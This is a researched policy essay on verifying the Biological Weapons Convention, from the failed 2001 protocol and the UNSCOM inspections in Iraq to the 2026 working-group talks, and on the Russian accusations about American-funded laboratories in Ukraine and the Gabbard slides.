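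The argument about cheaters was partly about the purpose of verification. Visitors to a declared vaccine plant would not have found a weapons laboratory that the government had left off its list. Supporters replied that random visits would still make cheating harder, because a government would have to keep illegal work out of its best-equipped buildings or prepare a convincing story for each of them, as Biopreparat did in 1991.

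The earlier worked example shows what a visit might be worth. A state's trust in its rival had fallen to 0.69 after it discovered secret research, and it needed a trust of 0.75 to hold back. Suppose that inspectors visit the rival's laboratory and find nothing wrong. They would get this result 95 times in 100 at an honest laboratory and 60 times in 100 at one that hides weapons work. Trust then rises to

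(0.69 × 0.95) / (0.69 × 0.95 + 0.31 × 0.60) ≈ 0.78,

and the state can hold back. If a weapons laboratory could pass 90 times in 100, trust would rise only to about 0.70. Supporters could say that even an imperfect visit might be enough to prevent an arms race. The Americans could answer that visits would be nearer the second kind, and that governments which mistook them for the first kind would trust a cheat. Neither side had good figures for how often a hidden programme would pass.

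The argument about secrets came from the same conflict between openness and security that limited nuclear inspections. American drug companies worried most about random visits, because a visitor might recognise a valuable strain or production method. But Britain and other countries had run practice visits to commercial plants and concluded that hosts could protect such information. American companies had also accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The worry that declarations would expose weaknesses in biodefence was harder to answer, but governments could have declared the sites without listing those weaknesses.

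News of the three secret American threat-assessment projects broke six weeks after Mahley's speech, and some critics concluded that Washington had rejected the protocol to protect that work. The projects would have been awkward to explain to visitors under the protocol, but the companies' objections, and doubts within the American government, were several years older.

Other governments had also weakened the draft. Russia wanted agreed lists of microbes and permitted quantities, which a violator might have used to argue that any amount below the limit was legal. China and several developing countries resisted random visits. The United States had pressed for lighter visits, then said the result was too weak to catch violators. That December the treaty's review conference broke down on its last day, when the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate.

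### What inspectors found in Iraq

When the protocol failed, diplomats had already been through one long round of intrusive biological inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave a special commission, UNSCOM, the right to go anywhere in Iraq, question anyone and destroy anything forbidden.

In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons programme. When the first biological inspection team arrived in August, Iraqi officials admitted to a small military research effort. They had already levelled some of the buildings at its main site, Salman Pak. For the next three years the inspectors had suspicions, especially about al-Hakam, but could not prove them.

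UN inspectors made the decisive discovery in early 1995 by comparing Iraq's purchases of growth medium, a nutrient mixture for growing microbes, with its needs. Hospitals use small amounts of the mixture to test patients for infection. Iraq's hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, but foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tons in 1988. Iraq could not account for about 17 tons. Its officials offered a series of poor explanations, and on 1 July 1995 they admitted that Iraq had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk. They still denied putting either into weapons.

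In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Within days Iraq admitted that it had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents before the war. It also led the inspectors to a farm where they found more than half a million pages of documents, and it blamed Kamel for hiding them. The inspectors oversaw the demolition of al-Hakam in 1996.

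Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, writes that UNSCOM forced Iraq to admit both to producing biological agents and to putting them in weapons, and that this disproved the common view that biological inspections cannot work. The sequence of events fully supports her on production, which Iraq admitted before Kamel defected, but Iraq admitted to the weapons only once it feared what he would reveal. The inspectors also had advantages that no voluntary treaty would give them, because Iraq had lost a war and was under severe sanctions. Even so, it held out for more than four years.

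Inspections disarmed Iraq but did not make its enemies trust it. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, but it had no witnesses and few records to prove it. In 1998 international experts reviewed its latest "full, final and complete" account and found it inadequate. Iraq distrusted the inspectors in turn, and with some reason. American newspapers reported in early 1999 that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to listen to the communications of Saddam's bodyguards. The inspectors had already left by then, shortly before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998.

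A new UN team carried out more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no sign that Iraq had revived its programmes, but the United States invaded anyway. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and that it had given up hope of a serious programme after losing al-Hakam. If Iraq had destroyed its weapons in front of inspectors, as the Soviet Union did with its missiles under the INF Treaty, it would have had much better evidence that they were gone, though perhaps not enough to prevent the war.

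### What openness can do by itself

Bertherat and colleagues, of the UN's disarmament research institute, ask what openness can achieve without powers like UNSCOM's. They argue that openness is unlikely to discourage weapons programmes by itself but can reduce the pressure for an arms race when combined with other measures. The collection's editors summarise this slightly differently, calling openness "necessary but not sufficient".

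The evidence for declarations is mainly historical. Incomplete knowledge of a rival has repeatedly encouraged governments to look into biological weapons. For example, German agents infected their enemies' animals during the First World War, and patchy reports of this prompted several countries to start programmes in the following decades. This history supports the idea that better information would help, but does not show how much. The evidence includes no case in which a declaration persuaded a government to cancel a programme, and such a case would be hard to find because few governments would admit to having had a programme.

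In 2011 France proposed peer review, a more demanding kind of openness in which a government invites foreign experts to look at part of its work, such as a laboratory or its system for controlling dangerous microbes. Thirty-five countries from different regions have since taken part in reviews or similar visits. The host chooses the visitors, the subject and how much they see, and some members regard such visits as a distraction from real verification. Bertherat and colleagues suggest that groups of like-minded states agree in advance on what visitors may examine. This would make the visits more informative, but like-minded states have the least need for them because they already get on well.

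Yassif and her co-authors propose that institutions volunteer for detailed assessments in return for faster regulatory review, easier access to funding or cheaper insurance. They want companies and universities to test the methods first, to find out whether assessors can be thorough without obtaining trade secrets. These rewards might attract private laboratories but would mean little to an army institute.

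Governments can also review their own biodefence programmes. The US Department of Homeland Security has a group that checks its projects against the BWC before they go ahead. Such a review might have stopped Clear Vision, the CIA's germ-bomb project, or at least brought objections to more senior officials. Internal review does less to reassure foreigners, who see neither the secret projects nor the reasons for approving them. Other proposals would give biodefence scientists a binding code of conduct and protect those who report violations.

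Analysts can gather some information without a government's consent by searching scientific papers, company accounts, job advertisements, satellite pictures and reports of unusual outbreaks. Bertherat and colleagues warn that none of these is likely to prove that a state has a weapons programme, and that a state hostile to the West is unlikely to believe a Western group's findings. They conclude that members also need a way to ask questions about what they learn, and a way to investigate if the answers do not satisfy them. Article V of the BWC provides only a weak way to ask questions, and investigations depend on the Security Council.

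### The working group

For two decades after 2001, members met every year to discuss the treaty but did not negotiate about verification. In 2022 a review conference set up a working group to recommend improvements on seven subjects:

- cooperation on peaceful biology
- advances in science and technology
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national laws
- help for a country that suffers a biological attack
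- the treaty's organisation and finances

The group decides by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. Its chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, hoped to finish in December 2025 but ran out of time. His draft at that point included a new group to work out ways of checking compliance, possibly legally binding ones. According to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting of members, which ended after one day instead of three.

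### The American proposal to use AI

The United States had unexpectedly reopened the question of verification three months earlier. On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust." Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). Fluegel doubted that AI could verify the treaty by itself but thought the president's interest was valuable after many years of American reluctance.

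The government published no plan afterwards and sent the working group no paper. On 15 December Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official who later accused China of a secret nuclear test, explained the idea to diplomats at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, notice worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification at the end, but did not connect it with AI. The Trench adds that the American speakers avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system or keep confidence in it.

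AI could help analysts search the published biology, which is more than any human can read, but it would also produce false alarms. If a system scanned 100,000 laboratories, ten of which did weapons work, and flagged nine-tenths of the weapons laboratories and 1 per cent of the others, it would flag nine weapons laboratories and about 1,000 innocent ones. Somebody would then have to visit them, which the BWC gives nobody the right to do. Rivals would also have to trust the system's data and design, and Moscow and Beijing are unlikely to accept an American system's findings about their laboratories.

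### The negotiations of 2026

When the working group met again in August 2026, it had ten days of negotiation left out of more than sixty. Delegates began by reopening paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the chairman ended the first day early and told them to go home and "think about if they want to be serious". The next day he announced that they had formally agreed 90.6 per cent of the text. In September he put the share with provisional agreement at 93 per cent, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Embaixador brasileiro diz que consenso global é crucial para salvar Convenção* (2026). These figures are less encouraging than they look, because governments can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails.

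The group made some progress on a new body to advise members about scientific developments, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Members could still not agree on export controls, which had also divided them in the 1990s. They also disagreed about economic sanctions and about whether the new bodies should themselves need consensus to act.

The United States questioned the term "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, which suggests that its position had changed less since 2001 than Trump's speech implied. It also opposed letting non-members, such as the European Union, fund cooperation projects. The Netherlands, which wanted the EU to contribute, said it would probably not contribute its own money if the EU could not.

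Russia and Iran had raised the most objections in recent sessions, and a week before the August meeting their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the BWC. Russia has often called for a legally binding protocol, but it has kept its military biological institutes closed to foreign inspectors. In August it pressed the group to consider adding military laboratories abroad to the yearly declarations. The proposal would embarrass the United States more than Russia, but it is a reasonable subject for a declaration. Iran, which American and Israeli aircraft had bombed earlier in the year, submitted a paper on banning attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

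China has also long supported a binding protocol and blames the United States for blocking one. In August it argued for keeping a sentence on the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that Tianjin University developed with Johns Hopkins University in the United States and an association of science academies. China had first wanted members to "endorse" the guidelines but would now accept "acknowledge". The United States wanted to delete the sentence.

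Meyer told Sputnik Brasil that accusations between the United States and Russia about secret biological programmes were making the talks harder, and that dialogue had been easier during the Cold War. He also said there was a practical difficulty, since someone could make a biological weapon in a brewery or a cheese factory.

The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged the delegates to agree on a report that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The proposals before them included the scientific advisory body, a system for cooperation and a path towards stronger verification. The BWC's members were due to meet the following week to set dates for the 2027 review conference. Meyer had warned in August that the group should write recommendations the conference could put into effect at once,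 because members might otherwise have to wait for the next one, in 2032.

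## The dispute over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine

The American government paid to build and repair laboratories in Ukraine, and the accusation about them is the best known of those that Meyer thought were making the Geneva talks harder. The money came from the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. Congress created the programme in 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed, to keep Soviet weapons and materials out of the wrong hands. In its first years the programme worked mainly in Russia, where it destroyed missiles and improved security at nuclear stores.

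The biological side grew more slowly. The Soviet army had abandoned laboratories across the former republics, and some of the new governments did not know what they had inherited, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Biological Security Engagement in Ukraine* (2022). By the late 1990s many of the laboratories were in disrepair, had lost expert staff and had poor security for their collections of dangerous microbes. American officials feared theft, accidents and that unpaid weapons scientists would work for somebody else.

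The Pentagon signed an agreement with Ukraine in August 2005. By March 2022 it had spent about $200 million on 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites, according to a Department of Defense fact sheet. The money paid for safety equipment, training and new buildings, and Ukraine owned and ran all the sites. One aim was to move scattered pathogen collections into fewer and safer places, such as a central laboratory at the anti-plague institute in Odesa.

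The programme was not secret. The American embassy in Kyiv described it on its website, the Pentagon included it in its yearly budget requests, and Congress discussed it at public hearings.

A suspicious reader could still find cause for worry in the public record. A budget request for 2022 said the programme looked for diseases that "could affect the armed forces of the United States or its allies." The agency in charge, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), had run Bacchus, one of the three secret projects the press exposed in 2001. DTRA's *Ukraine Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* acknowledges that it gave Ukraine's Defence Ministry three mobile diagnostic laboratories. When a government gathers dangerous microbes into one well-guarded building to keep them safe, the building looks like a weapons store.

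Russia knew the programme better than most other critics because it had been a partner. American-funded biological projects ran inside Russia from 1996 to 2014 (DTRA, 2022). Until 2014 Russia also sat on the board of an international science centre that approved similar projects in Georgia, Kazakhstan and Armenia. The Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet on WMD Threat Reduction Efforts* says Moscow repeatedly approved the kind of work it now condemns. The partnership ended after Russia seized Crimea.

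### The accusations of 2022

Russia and China had said for years that the American programmes in Ukraine, Georgia and Kazakhstan were military. On 6 March 2022, ten days after Russia began its full-scale invasion, a Russian spokesman announced that Russian forces had uncovered an "emergency cleanup of traces of a military biological program" that the Pentagon had funded. Ukraine's health ministry had ordered laboratories to destroy dangerous samples after the invasion began, and the World Health Organization gave similar advice. Both a weapons laboratory and a responsible public health laboratory would have destroyed their samples as troops approached, so the order was very weak evidence of either.

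Two days later Victoria Nuland, a senior State Department official, told a Senate committee that Ukraine had biological research facilities and that she was worried Russian troops might seize them. She was describing a safety risk, but people who believed the Russian story took her remark as a confession.

China's foreign ministry supported Russia that week. Citing American figures, it said the United States had 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries, and it asked Washington to open them to outside inspection. One spokesman said the Russian operation had "uncovered the secret of the U.S. labs in Ukraine", according to Reason's *Tulsi Gabbard's Not-So-Shocking Revelation of U.S.-Funded Veterinary Biolabs in Ukraine*. China had reason to change the subject because it was under pressure for refusing to let independent researchers investigate how Covid-19 began. But its request for inspections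 was consistent with its long support for a binding protocol to the BWC.

At a Security Council meeting on 11 March, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the UN was "not aware" of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine. She also said that the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate, so her statement was a weaker rebuttal than many news reports suggested.

### What the two proceedings settled

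In June 2022 Russia asked for a formal consultative meeting under Article V of the BWC, the first since Cuba's in 1997. Members met in Geneva in late August and early September. Russia presented documents that it said its troops had captured, and cited an American patent for a drone that releases disease-carrying mosquitoes and a Ukrainian company's enquiry to a Turkish drone maker about aerosol sprayers. The patent belonged to a private inventor, and a patent office does not endorse or build what it registers. Russian officials treated a private individual's idea as evidence of American policy, as had happened with the "ethnic weapons" article of 1970.

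Ukraine and the United States answered with details of their cooperation. The Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, in *U.S. Director of National Intelligence Caught Repeating Russian Propaganda*, says the consultations found no evidence of weapons work. That was the view of most delegations that took a side, but the meeting reached no finding because members decide by consensus and Russia would not accept the answers.

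In October, Russia then used Article VI to complain to the Security Council and proposed that a commission of all fifteen Council members investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even without a veto.

The vote showed that Russia had persuaded almost no one that its evidence justified an inquiry. Because no international inspector visited the laboratories, the vote could not settle what was in them. The commission probably would not have settled this either, since Russia and the United States would both have been members. But three governments that called the accusation absurd had voted against investigating it, and Russia could cite those votes afterwards.

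### The documents of June 2026

The accusation revived in June 2026 with help from Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence. In March 2022, when she was a former congresswoman, Gabbard had said that the United States funded 25 to 30 laboratories in Ukraine and that they might release dangerous microbes during the fighting. Senator Mitt Romney accused her of "parroting false Russian propaganda". She later said she had been talking about safety and had not accused anyone of making weapons.

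On 12 June, shortly before she left office, Gabbard announced evidence that the United States had funded more than 120 biological laboratories in over 30 countries. ODNI's press release, *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), said that officials had "knowingly withheld" this from the public and that powerful people had falsely denied the laboratories existed. It also said some of the laboratories had done gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities and can make it more dangerous.

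The evidence consisted of four slides, all about Ukraine.

| Slide | Contents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assessment of a veterinary institute in Kharkiv | Draft by intelligence analysts, partly blacked out |
| 2 | Map and list of microbes, headed "Over 40 Labs Built and Supported" | Gabbard's office |
| 3 | Costs and contractors for four laboratories, about $9.25 million in all | Cites the American embassy's website |
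| 4 | "Web of Connections to U.S. BW Defense Industry" | Includes a table from a contractor's 2019 plan, already online |

The first slide contained the most new information. The analysts thought the Kharkiv institute "probably houses at least some dangerous pathogens", according to NTD's *US Funded More Than 40 Biolabs in Ukraine, Declassified Documents Show* (2026). They also reported that it still had safety problems in 2019, especially in rooms where staff handled brucellosis bacteria. Gabbard's worry about safety therefore had some basis. But the analysts mentioned Russia's claim about "BW work in a basement lab" (biological warfare) to warn that the institute was a target for Russian information operations. On the same slide, they noted that the Pentagon's funding of the institute was public, as the news site NOTUS pointed out.

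The second slide's wording sounds much worse than the facts behind it. ODNI (2026) described a "Repository of BW and disease causing pathogens", among them anthrax, plague and Ebola, and said that the laboratories stored warfare agents left over from Soviet times. The United States funded the programme to secure old Soviet collections, so their presence was no sign that the money was misused. The map put Kyiv in the wrong part of the country, at a village of the same name, and marked the region of Zakarpattia as a city.

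The fourth slide was the most embarrassing because its graphic closely matched one on page 83 of a document Russia had sent to the Security Council in 2022, as the activist Laura Loomer noticed. Gabbard's office may have copied it from Russia, or both may have used the contractor's plan. Gabbard had presented the slides as "never before seen intelligence". Two days after the release, her office said it had compiled the fourth slide's data from open sources and checked them against government ones, according to The Deep Dive's *What Gabbard Called Never-Before-Seen Intelligence Was a Decades-Old Pentagon Program*.

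Pandora Report (2026), the newsletter of the biodefence programme that Koblentz directs at George Mason University, concluded that nothing in the slides substantiated Gabbard's allegations and that no slide came from a finished intelligence report. Its writers have long opposed the Russian story, but *Gabbard Reveals Declassified Records of U.S.-Funded Biolabs Abroad*, on the conservative American site Legal Insurrection, praised the disclosure and also acknowledged that it contained no direct evidence of offensive work. The article still said that gain-of-function research had certainly taken place. The slides do not show that, and DTRA says it sponsored none in Ukraine.

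Some of the criticism of Gabbard went too far. NOTUS reported that she was promoting a theory about secret weapons manufacturing, but in her press release she alleged hidden funding and risky research and did not mention weapons. She argued that the records supported concerns that others had dismissed as misinformation (Macias, 2026, *Gabbard says declassified biolab records validate concerns previously dismissed as misinformation*, Fox News). Her office published nothing about the laboratories outside Ukraine and may hold better evidence about them. But her claim of a cover-up was wrong about Ukraine, because the Pentagon had announced in 2022 that it supported 46 sites there, more than the "over 40" on her slide.

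Russia was quick to use the release. On 19 June General Alexei Rtishchev, who heads Russia's nuclear, chemical and biological defence troops, called the slides "the latest proof" that Ukraine was breaking the BWC, according to RT's *US biolabs revelations vindicate Russian warnings*. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that he pointed to the map and its list of diseases. The BWC allows peaceful work with the microbes that cause these diseases, and the slides contained nothing about bombs, sprayers or bulk production. A network of Russian social media accounts published at least six fake videos about the release in one day, according to researchers quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia*.

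### Accusations since 1949

Leitenberg (2016), in *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons*, traces Russian accusations of this kind to 1949 and 1950, when Soviet propaganda said the United States was testing plague on the Inuit. The best evidence of what the accusers believed comes from the Korean War. On 8 May 1951, North Korea first accused the Americans of using biological weapons in the war. China, North Korea and the Soviet Union began a far larger campaign early in 1952.

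The United States proposed that the International Committee of the Red Cross investigate, but the Soviet Union vetoed the resolution. China and North Korea instead invited sympathetic foreign scientists, who endorsed the charge.

On 2 May 1953, two months after Stalin's death, the Soviet leadership secretly told Mao Zedong that reports of American germ warfare in Korea had rested on false information and that the accusations "were fictitious". The message is one of twelve related documents published in 1998 by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. Others describe how Soviet advisers helped the North Koreans create false areas of infection for the investigators to find. Moscow stopped making the accusation but never publicly withdrew it.

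The message also said that Soviet leaders had been "misled". This claim suited men who were competing to succeed Stalin and wanted to blame someone else, and it is hard to reconcile with the work of their own advisers. Even a private admission can contain an excuse, but it is difficult to see why Moscow would have told an ally that a useful accusation was false if it was true.

Some people still defend the charge, objecting that researchers received copies of the documents, not the originals. Leitenberg reproduces two more documents that he thinks authenticate the copies. China and North Korea still maintain the accusation, as History News Network's *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (2016) notes.

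The charge may have begun as an honest mistake. Wu Zhili, who ran the Chinese army's medical service in Korea, wrote in a memoir published after his death that soldiers had found insects on the snow in early 1952 and their commanders had suspected an American attack. His specialists found no evidence of one, but Beijing had already made the accusation public and did not want to withdraw it. If he is right, the misreading became a fabrication within a few weeks, with no change in the public wording.

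True accusations have made false ones easier to believe. At a trial in Khabarovsk in 1949, Soviet prosecutors said the United States was sheltering Ishii Shiro, the head of Japan's germ warfare programme, to keep his research. *Biological Warfare in the Korean War*, which defends the Korean charges, notes that American officials dismissed this as propaganda. The Americans had in fact given Ishii immunity in exchange for his data, so people who learned this later had good reason to doubt the next American denial.

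In the 1980s the KGB spread a story that American scientists had created the AIDS virus at Fort Detrick. More recently Russian officials have concentrated on the Lugar Center, a laboratory in Georgia that the Pentagon helped to build, accusing it of deadly experiments on local people. Georgia let foreign experts tour it in 2018, but Russian experts did not join them, and the accusations continued.

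The United States has also made a false accusation or two. It was right about Sverdlovsk, but its claim that the Soviet Union was using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Asia is unproven and probably false, according to a history from East Carolina University. Many scientists now think the yellow spots were bee droppings. American officials seem to have believed the claim, as most of them believed the 2003 accusation about Iraq.

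### Belief or advantage

The Korean question was settled by a Russian archive, but no such archive is open for 2022, so the case for sincerity rests on circumstantial evidence. The officers who make the accusations come from a ministry that kept its biological institutes out of the joint programmes. Their predecessors in the service believed for twenty years that the Americans were hiding a weapons programme, a belief the Americans had deliberately encouraged. The officers would therefore already have had a general suspicion of the Pentagon.

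The charge against Ukraine is harder to believe. Russia took over two of the Ukrainian laboratories in 2014, after the American programme had upgraded them. DTRA said in its fact sheet that it knew of no attempt to use those two for propaganda. Russian forces also held Kherson, the site of one of the four laboratories on Gabbard's third slide, from March to November 2022. They could search the building, question staff and read the files, which is more than any BWC procedure allows. Russia published papers about disease research, but no evidence of a weapon or of large-scale production.

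The timing also suggests that Russia made the accusation for its own advantage. A government that feared a weapons programme next door could have asked for consultations under Article V at any time after 2005, but Russia did so only once it was fighting a war it needed to justify. Writers at War on the Rocks, an American defence website, thought Moscow might be preparing a pretext for using such weapons itself or trying to justify the invasion to Russians. Russia has not used such weapons, so the second explanation fits better. The accusation may also give Russia cover for its own work. Pandora Report notes that Russia is building a new maximum-security laboratory at a military virology institute, and the State Department says Russia has an offensive programme.

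Most likely, Russian officials sincerely distrust American military biology in general and have used this accusation with little regard for whether it is true. Someone who is sure the Americans are hiding something may not care much that the evidence about a particular site is weak.

Some Russian material seems designed to let readers draw a false conclusion themselves. Slides on the website of MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university, put an American-funded project to monitor bird flu near the Black Sea next to figures on outbreaks in Russia. Wild birds carry the virus along their migration routes, so scientists would study it in the places where outbreaks occur. A reader who does not know this may conclude that the project caused the outbreaks.

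### How disclosure fed suspicion

In 2022 the American government answered the accusations by publishing more about the programme, and this seems to have worked reasonably well with undecided governments. Russia got two votes, though some of the ten governments that abstained may simply have wanted to stay out of the quarrel. It is also unclear how well the same approach worked in the 1950s. War on the Rocks says that direct rebuttal discredited the Korean War charges in most of the world, while the East Carolina history says much of the western European left and many poorer countries found them credible.

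The disclosure of 2026 had the opposite effect because the government contradicted itself. An admission is usually more convincing than a denial, since people seldom confess to things they have not done. Suppose a foreign official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the Americans hid weapons work in Ukraine, and then hears their intelligence chief say that officials covered up laboratories there. If he thinks she would be five times as likely to say this if the weapons work were real than if it were not, his estimate rises to 36 per cent. If he recognises that she is attacking a previous administration, and thinks she would be only 1.2 times as likely to say it, his estimate rises to 12 per cent. Russian broadcasters had a strong incentive to present the statement as a confession by the United States rather than as an attack on a previous administration.

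The release also made it harder to see that Washington had earlier been open about the laboratories. The State Department publicly explained the Ukrainian programme in April 2020, but the Kyiv Independent reports that the page is no longer available. Someone who now checks whether Washington concealed the laboratories will find the director of national intelligence's claim that it did, but not the State Department's explanation.

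A hostile audience can also treat any disclosure as incomplete. On 25 June Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said she hoped the United States would "finally dare to disclose all the existing facts", according to Sputnik's *Russia Hopes for Concrete Moves From US on Biolabs It Funds* (2026). Even if Washington published every contract it signed, she could still say it was hiding others. The blacked-out lines on Gabbard's first slide made her request for more sound reasonable, though they probably protected intelligence sources.

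The argument also depends on confusing what American officials denied. DisinfoWatch, a Canadian group that tracks propaganda, distinguishes between research laboratories, American help with their safety, and weapons production. American officials acknowledged the laboratories and the safety help but denied the weapons production. Gabbard and the Russian media both said the officials had denied that the laboratories existed, so each new document about an ordinary laboratory seemed to show that they had lied.

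Russia has continued to raise the issue. Sputnik's Chinese service reported that in September the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told a seminar on the BWC that some countries' military biological work abroad raised serious questions, and that he called for a way to examine such research under the treaty. Other governments could support that idea if Russia agreed to let the same examiners into its own military institutes.
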